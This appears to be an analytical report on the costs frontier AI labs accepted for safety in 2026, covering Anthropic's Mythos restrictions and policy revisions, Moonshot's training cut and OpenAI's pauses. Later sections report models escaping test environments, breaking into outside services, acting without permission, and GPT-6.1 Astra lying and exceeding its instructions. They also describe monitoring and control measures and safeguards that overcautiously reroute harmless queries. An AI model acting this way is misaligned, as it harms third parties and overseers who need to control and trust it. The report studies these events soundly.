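| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers | $10 and $50 |
| 6 October | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who qualify for one of three levels of access | $10 and $50 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research | $8 and $40 |

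Anthropic seems to have kept restricting Mythos after June because it was worried about misuse or its consequences for the company. A shortage of chips doesn't easily explain the restriction. Fable and Mythos have the same underlying model and the same price, and differ in their safeguards, so a customer who switches from one to the other should need about as much computing. A shortage may still have influenced the decision in April, when no version was on general sale.

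The restriction had other commercial benefits. It prevented companies without access to the model from distilling it, which means training their own weaker models on its answers. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Fable 5 declined requests related to distillation, security, biology and chemistry. Blocking distillation protects Anthropic's business more obviously than it protects the public. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

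Mythos Preview also brought Anthropic much attention. The company published a 244-page document on the model's abilities and risks, and *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that this was the company's first for a model it wasn't selling. Unlike with the first Claude in 2022, the whole industry knew what Anthropic was withholding, so the decision was a clearer signal but also better advertising.

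Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* raised a question cynics ask, which is why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. It found the company's actions understandable and only its justification for them unusual. Part of the answer is that Fable's safeguards let Anthropic sell most of the model's abilities while blocking some of the riskiest uses.

According to Anthropic, those safeguards also sent some harmless questions to the weaker model. Anthropic set them to be overcautious so that it could release Fable sooner. It says they rerouted questions, harmless or not, in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is only an upper limit, and it is not directly comparable with the weapons classifiers' one query in 2,000, because a session can contain many queries and customers whose questions are rerouted still get an answer.

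In this case, safety engineering gave Anthropic a product it could sell. In April it had no safeguards that it trusted with a model this capable, so it could either sell the model without adequate protection or not sell it widely. By June, every improvement in the safeguards also meant fewer annoyed customers. A lab that cared only about profit would fund this work if it expected the law, the government or its own large customers to object to an unprotected model.

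Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, noted that Anthropic's earlier Fable and Mythos models had been off the market because of government directives. Anthropic may have needed the later restrictions to keep the government's permission to sell, so the April decision is better evidence of the company's values.

It is hard to say whether rivals would have released such a model without the April restriction. By Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model yet developed on several coding tests, so outsiders could not see how a competitor would release an equally capable one. A lead also makes waiting less risky. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that is far ahead can take more safety precautions without losing the race, and Anthropic may have judged that nobody would overtake it in a few months.

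By November, keeping Mythos restricted cost Anthropic much less than it had in April. Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 to all users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and many of the organisations with the best reasons to want Mythos can apply for it. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that the price had also fallen by 20% from the previous version. The company still loses customers who want fewer safeguards and do not qualify for Mythos, but it no longer gives up general sales of its best model.

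### Moonshot's cut to its model's hacking ability

Moonshot cannot restrict its models in the same way, because it publishes their weights for anyone to download and run. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a developer that does this is less able to limit access, monitor use or update safeguards. Moonshot therefore tried to use training to make its next model less dangerous.

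Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. Maier (2026) described the changes in detail in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at hacking late in training. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It removed both from the public version's training but kept ordinary programming tasks.

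Moonshot then compared this version with a similar one trained on the full data, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws. The full version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the public version 81.0%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing the data therefore reduced the gain over Kimi K3 by about a sixth, from about 57 points to 48. Maier welcomed the comparison as unusual but pointed out that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

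Removing the data seems to have hurt Moonshot little in its main market. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A programming score for the version trained on the full data would show whether the removal also made K3.1 Pro worse at ordinary work. The model lost some abilities useful to security firms, and Moonshot had to sort its data and train a second version for comparison. But removing data, unlike running a classifier, adds nothing to the cost of each answer.

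A rival, DeepSeek, sold a model with more hacking ability. Constantin reported that its open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so the cut turned Moonshot's lead of almost five points into a deficit of almost the same size. This suggests that customers did not require the cut. But it is weak evidence of a sacrifice, because few businesses choose a model for its ability to break into software.

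Moonshot also had political reasons to look careful. A week before the announcement, China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws, AsiaOne reported. The proposal probably came too late to cause the decision, since Moonshot must have removed the data before it finished training, but the company may have expected new rules. The White House had also accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and scrutiny was growing after K3 escaped from a test environment in August.

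Governments had less reason to worry about K3's hacking ability than about its successor's. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2% in an outside evaluation, compared with an average of 76.2% for the best American models. As an open developer gets closer to those models, it gives up more by showing restraint, because it loses a chance to match or beat them. Restraint also matters more for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute warned that open models' growing hacking abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

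Moonshot has made only one such cut, so outsiders do not know whether it would accept a larger loss. It says it aims for its open models not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot argued that K3.1 Pro met this standard because the model was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The limit therefore rises whenever a closed lab releases a model that is better at hacking. If Anthropic or OpenAI moved ahead quickly, Moonshot could release a much more dangerous model and still meet its standard.

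Other labs could copy Moonshot's method without adding to their running costs. Maier suggested asking developers of open and closed models to publish the same comparison of versions with and without security data. If DeepSeek did so for V4.1-Flash, outsiders could see whether its 85.7% reflects a similar cut or none.

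## Anthropic's promise to pause and clauses that depend on rivals

Moonshot's limit on hacking ability rises whenever its rivals release better models. Anthropic made a much stricter promise in September 2023, when it published a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would stop training and releasing models if it could not make them safe enough, almost regardless of what other labs did. It withdrew this pause commitment in February 2026, and some of its remaining commitments now depend on what rivals do.

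A pause could cost far more than the safeguards described so far. If Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $16.8 billion were about to grow another 45%, a pause that kept it flat for three months would cost about $7.6 billion in sales, nearly twelve times the $640 million that the weapons classifiers might have cost in 2025.

### The promise and its exceptions

The original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, such as the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic later switched on for Opus 4. If a model became capable enough to need the next level, Anthropic had to have those safeguards ready or pause. Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic was the first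 company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones.

Version 1 made a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe, and AI could help to stop it.

Version 2, in October 2024, had a much broader exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. The exception required only one careless competitor, and any lab in a race is likely to have one. So the promise already depended on rivals in 2024, but the exception was in a footnote and many people seem to have missed it.

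Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy too. Version 2 extended the time allowed between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because teams had been rushing. Anthropic also admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Version 2.2 took effect in May 2025, the same month that Anthropic first used ASL-3. Under this version, ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee set on stealing a model. Anthropic argued that people seeking weapons were more likely to trick a public model than to steal one. That is plausible, but the company still relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it.

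The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every revision:

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Promise to pause, with an emergency exception |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Same promise, with an exception for careless rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrower security standard |
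| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No promise to pause; new reports and public goals |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see unredacted reports |

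Version 3.4 was still Anthropic's current policy on 12 November 2026, when *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) examined how the company was applying it.

### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Anthropic described the problem as a collective action problem. Its case has four premises:

1. The danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If a careful lab pauses alone, the least careful labs set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy.
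3. Tests often cannot show whether a model has passed a threshold, so a lab that declares one passed has weak evidence with which to persuade other labs and governments to act.
4. No company can reach the highest levels of security alone.

Anthropic concluded that it should promise only what it could do whatever its rivals did, and recommend the rest to the whole industry.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is hard to test, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it described had not yet arisen. In Gan's model, a lab that restrains itself alone still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%. But Gan assumes that all three labs are equally careful, which leaves out the danger Anthropic was worried about. The premise also suits Anthropic's commercial interests. A firm that cared only about profit would make the same argument, so readers can learn little from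 it about Anthropic's motives, even if it is correct.

The third premise has better evidence. Anthropic gave the example of biology, where its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly. Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not prove that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

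Ambiguity alone does not justify dropping a pause commitment, though. Anthropic had dealt with it before by assuming the worst, as when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. That was manageable, but assuming the worst at a higher level might have meant stopping work until the company had safeguards that nobody yet knew how to build.

For the fourth premise, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which grades security by the attackers it can stop. RAND says its top grade, level 5, is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise level 5. But Anthropic also moved level 4, which is meant to stop governments from stealing a model, out of its own commitments and into its recommendations for the industry.

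Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that by the time models reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. Instead, it said, governments had moved slowly and put competitiveness and growth first.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold passed if doing so forces it to stop work. Suppose the evidence about a new model is evenly balanced. If the declaration would cost $7.6 billion, managers will be tempted to keep asking for more tests. If it only requires them to publish a report, it is easier for them to be honest.

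Anthropic had faced a close call of this kind just before the rewrite. Under its old policy, once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but said that this was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, so it was not hiding the problem, but the timing also fits the simpler explanation that the company removed a rule that was about to become burdensome.

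### How binding the promise was

Some critics complained that Anthropic had made the pause commitment sound more binding than it was. Karnofsky anticipated this complaint in a post on the day of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had always warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", so that it could not back out later.

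Williams and Freund thought Anthropic itself had given this impression and failed to correct it. They also noted that some people believe the original commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

Karnofsky's reply is right about the text but doesn't fully answer the complaint. While outsiders believed that Anthropic had made a binding promise, the company could gain trust and recruits from that belief, and the footnote made it easier to get out of the promise later. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by putting the exception in its main description of the policy.

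The promise still had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, because staff had to treat the safeguards as a condition of launching a model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But the promise ended before it required Anthropic to pause, so nobody will find out whether the company would have done so.

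### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern was that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. An actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. If a company reports that the risk is too high but goes ahead anyway, its report would not have the same effect.

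They were less worried than some other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought the company could keep the promise and pause when necessary, keep it and use the footnote to avoid pausing, or drop it and explain why. They preferred an honest withdrawal to using the footnote, which they thought would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when the models added a lot.

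Anthropic could also have made smaller promises that it could keep on its own. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff or amount of spending for its safety goals, or a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain level of capability. Anthropic included neither, though both would be cheap compared with a pause and easier for outsiders to check than a promise to keep risk acceptable.

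They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. Anthropic's argument implies that only regulation can solve the problem, so they thought the company should have been pushing harder for it. Amodei later called for a slowdown and for new laws.

### What Anthropic kept, weakened and added

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
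|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Promised if safeguards were not ready, with exceptions | Promised only in some situations that depend on rivals |
| Weapons safeguards (ASL-3) | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by governments | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Written case that Anthropic had made the risk acceptable | Safety goals; a written case is recommended for the industry |
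| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Not covered |
| Sabotage by AI models | No separate category | New category |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular series | Every three to six months |
| Public safety goals | None required | Frontier Safety Roadmap |

Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but did not remove any safeguard it was already using. The promises matter more for judging its commitment, because the safeguards future models need will cost more.

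The main addition is the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to describe how its models could cause a catastrophe, what it has done to prevent that, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The reports also cover some models that only its own staff use. The chief executive and one other officer can normally approve a report, but if Anthropic justifies a decision largely by arguing that rivals' models are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it.

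Anthropic still decides what to leave out of the public version. It must commission an outside review if a report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and omits information readers would need to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of any report, but Anthropic may keep that review private. Anthropic previously had to give the full text to every employee with regular clearance, but version 3.4 reduced this to at least 200 employees. Those employees are an important check because they can object if the public version is misleading.

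An early outside review found a problem of this kind. In its report for August 2026, Anthropic said that the available signs suggested its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", the level at which its threshold applies. METR had access to the unredacted report and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Anthropic's statement was true, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the figure was to the threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already passed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

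The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of public goals with dates. Anthropic says the goals are not "hard commitments", but that it will grade its own progress openly and try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot reach it.

Anthropic has met several goals so far. By early April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it had launched a set of ambitious security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is much easier than succeeding at it, so the launches show little. A harder goal was to find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed this goal in October, after building an automated system and comparing the results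 with those of outside testers between April and September.

The company can also add goals as circumstances change. In October it gave itself until 15 January 2027 to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Like the other goals, this one would cost Anthropic far less than a pause.

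### Passing the threshold without having to pause

On 10 November 2026, nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It had written the promise for this kind of threshold.

The threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, meaning that a lab makes two years of normal progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold improvement, so a lab would have to achieve that in one year to double its pace. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

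Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. This supports Karnofsky's argument about incentives, because the company declared the threshold met before any released model had clearly crossed it. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, which gives a company other reasons to warn investors early.

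Under the old policy, Anthropic would have needed stricter safeguards before continuing with a model that could speed up AI research this dramatically, unless it used its exception for careless rivals. Under version 3.4, it can keep training models while it pursues a required list of plans. These include keeping records of all its critical AI development and using AI to search them for signs of sabotage by employees or models. Anthropic also has to report its progress and submit the reports to at least one outside reviewer.

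Anthropic slowed some of its work in 2026, although the policy did not require it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had disclosed three incidents in July in which its models acted without permission during security tests. In one, an outside company had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models. By September it had resumed most of this training, but some high-risk parts remained on hold until staff could review them or improve monitoring.

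It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, starting in April. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security targets before it could return. This had a commercial cost because customers pay for features.

The partial pause is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if rivals did not pause, because OpenAI had already announced a similar one. Both companies were also reportedly preparing to sell shares, and more incidents would have worried investors. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step in an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). But he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

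On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had gone further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Customers already had a new model, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. The cost of the pause will depend on how long it lasts and what competitors release in the meantime.

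*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced this, rejected a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. It added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is also a promise to pause, but it depends entirely on what the company's leaders believe, and no outsider could show that they had broken it.

### The three situations in Anthropic's policy

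The current policy still contains two promises to delay, in an appendix about competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those above the threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

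Anthropic also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can already make that argument. It must then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

The appendix covers a third situation, in which a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it but does not commit to any delay.

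A single careless competitor close behind Anthropic can cancel both promises to delay, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not every competitor has strong safeguards. Yet Anthropic gave this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The promises apply only when delay would cost the company relatively little, either because nobody is close enough to overtake it or because everyone close to it is being careful too.

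Anthropic is also free to continue when it is unsure about its rivals. Each promise applies only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. Under the old policy, by contrast, it treated doubt about a model's abilities as a reason for more safeguards.

The promises still have some value because they tell outsiders what to expect from Anthropic, whereas a firm that cared only about profit might use a clear lead to win more customers rather than to improve safety. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. But the November 2026 announcement probably triggered neither promise, since Anthropic would have struggled to show that OpenAI was far behind or that every close rival had strong safeguards.

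### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's competitor clause works in the opposite direction. Anthropic's appendix says when it will do more because of rivals, while OpenAI's clause says when it may do less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with the case where another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and weaker safeguards than OpenAI has promised. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of capability if it meets these conditions:

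- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly admits that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. Its conditions are stricter in some ways than those in Anthropic's old footnote, since OpenAI must keep stronger safeguards than the careless rival. If OpenAI follows these conditions, outsiders will at least learn if it lowers its standards.

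The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose one careless release creates a 10% annual risk of a serious attack, and each further careless release adds only one percentage point because attackers already have a model they can use. Four more labs could each release carelessly and say they were adding little, even though together they would raise the risk from 10% to 14%.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its safety advisers decide whether a new model's safeguards are good enough, the framework has them consider the risk that other companies' models already create. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this influenced a decision. Rivals' carelessness could therefore lower the standard for a particular release even if OpenAI never formally changed its requirements.

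If a model reached the critical level, the framework also committed OpenAI to halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 its Astra model was approaching that level for hacking, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. The 2025 version was still in use on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level.

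OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. But both OpenAI and Anthropic set out to rewrite their rules when a model was close to a level at which those rules would become expensive. Outsiders should give a company less credit for a strict rule about future models if it can change the rule before those models arrive.

Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest of the three. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one lab adopted them. The company said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Anthropic similarly separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry a year later. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind did not commit to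 announcing that it was lowering its standards or to keeping stronger safeguards than the careless rival.

### When a matching rule holds standards up

A clause that ties a company's safeguards to its rivals' can raise or lower safety, depending on where the companies start and how well they can observe each other. Suppose outsiders could score two companies' safeguards from 0 to 100. A rule like OpenAI's lets a company weaken its safeguards if its rival's are weaker, but requires it to stay five points above its estimate of the rival's score. A rule like Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards requires a company to raise its own to the highest level it can confirm its rival has reached.

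| Rule that both labs follow | Scores at the start (Alder, Birch) | What the labs can observe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May weaken | 80, 80 | Everything | 80, 80 |
| May weaken | 80, 50 | Everything | 55, 50 |
| May weaken | 80, 80 | Each underestimates the other by 10 points | Both keep falling |
| Must match | 40, 40 | Everything | 40, 40 |
| Must match | 40, 70 | Everything | 70, 70 |
| Must match | 40, 70 | Alder can confirm only 50 of Birch's 70 points | 50, 70 |

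If both labs start with high safety levels and can see each other's clearly, permission to weaken safeguards does no harm, because neither lab has an excuse to use it. If Birch starts at 50, Alder can drop to 55, which keeps it slightly safer than Birch but gives up most of its earlier advantage.

Two careful labs can also push each other's scores down by mistake. In the third row, Alder thinks that Birch is at 70 and lowers its own score to 75. Birch then thinks that Alder is at 65 and goes down to 70. Alder then thinks that Birch is at 60 and goes down to 65, and so on, five points at a time. Neither lab has broken the rule. The scores fall because the error of ten points is larger than the required margin of five. If the required margin were ten points, or the labs could measure each other to within five, neither would ever be allowed to lower its score.

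A duty to match never lowers standards, but it doesn't raise them if both labs start low. One lab has to raise its standards first, perhaps because of a law or its own concern about safety. Here too, poor information leads to a worse result, because Alder does not have to match safeguards it cannot confirm.

The duty can also encourage a lab to go first. Suppose strong safeguards cost each lab $30 million a year, and a lab that adopts them alone also loses $40 million of profit to its rival. Each lab values the reduction in danger at $25 million for every lab that adopts them. Birch then loses $45 million overall if it adopts them alone, but each lab gains $20 million if both do. Birch will therefore go first if it believes there is at least a 69% chance that Alder will follow.

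But once Birch has acted, Alder gains $20 million if it keeps its promise and $65 million if it breaks it. Birch will trust the promise only if breaking it would cost Alder at least the $45 million difference, for example in lost customers or a fine. Anthropic's own promise to match rivals is easier to escape than Alder's, because the company only has to try to match them, and only if the safeguard would cost it no more than it cost the rival.

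Williams and Freund describe the change in Anthropic's policy in similar terms. The company used to start with a high standard that it could lower if rivals did not keep up, but now it starts with a lower one that it will raise only if rivals raise theirs first or if it has a clear lead. The old approach was safer as long as most labs were careful and Anthropic resisted lowering its standard.

Both approaches need better information than labs now have about each other. In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", Quartz (2026) reported. Safeguards may be easier to check, because outsiders can test a released model. METR now has assessors inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.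 If both companies gave permission, it could tell each whether the other's safeguards were really weaker, without revealing how they work.

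## OpenAI's training pause and shelved model in 2026

OpenAI had promised to put safeguards in place during development if a model reached the company's critical level, and in August 2026 it had to act on that promise. At the time, Anthropic was saying publicly that it did not need to slow down. It had withdrawn its own promise to pause before having to keep it.

### How the pause began and ended

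In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI then stopped research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, but had to check each kind of job before letting it resume.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the critical level for hacking. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

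OpenAI described a wider slowdown on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it looked for weaknesses in its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, and that other research and product work continued.

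The largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, but it judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

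### The second halt and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September another model in training reached the internet, with much less serious results. While working on a search task, it sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the network settings. OpenAI said its monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours (reported by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

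Under its August rules, OpenAI expected staff to stop an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. If this alert was top-priority, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it investigated and added blocks in two independent parts of the system.

During this halt, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, but also more deceptive and more willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI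 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it filled the role OpenAI had planned for GPT-6.1, customers waited at most two months longer for the improvement.

### What the delays cost

| What OpenAI held back | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Before the announcement of 18 August | Two weeks |
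| Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | Start date not given |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Shelved, with GPT-6.2 following in November |

The only outside estimate in dollars covers a small part of the total cost. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the July breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, so even $15 million was less than seven hours of revenue. This spending is also poor evidence of commitment to safety, since any company would investigate how its own systems had attacked someone else's.

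Rebuilding the research systems probably cost more. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. It had to separate risky jobs from the internet and from one another, remove shared services that a model might exploit, and reduce standing access rights. The Deep View reported that Altman told TIME the company had also moved a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring. OpenAI could otherwise have used them to develop new products.

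The cost of shelving GPT-6.1 depends on how much revenue it would have added. With revenue of $20 billion a year, a 5% increase would have been worth about $83 million a month and a 20% increase about $333 million. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. Customers who might have left for a rival had new OpenAI models to try, which probably kept the loss towards the lower end of that range.

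OpenAI also accepted a less convenient product when it released GPT-6 Astra. It warned that the model's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks that an agent carries out alone and work unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI expected "more friction than we ultimately intend" and planned to reduce it later.

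### What 20% monitoring means for a whole company

OpenAI quantified only the overhead of monitoring, which it estimated at roughly 20% of the computing used for the monitored inference, meaning the running of a model to produce output. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity for every word fragment it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards.

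The 20% is a share of the computing that OpenAI monitors, not of its total computing power. If the company used 100 units of computing and monitored 30 of them, monitoring would take 20% of 30, or 6 units, which is 6% of the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot work out how much computing the monitoring takes overall.

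| Share of all computing that is monitored | Bill at 20% overhead | Bill if the overhead fell to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% of the total | 0.2% |
| 30% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 12% | 1.2% |

For a company of OpenAI's size, 6% of computing capacity would be a large amount, about 114 of the 1,900 megawatts it had at the end of 2025. If revenue rises in line with capacity, as Friar's figures suggest, that much computing could bring in about $1.2 billion a year (6% of $20 billion in annual revenue), which is at least 80 times the estimated cost of investigating the breach.

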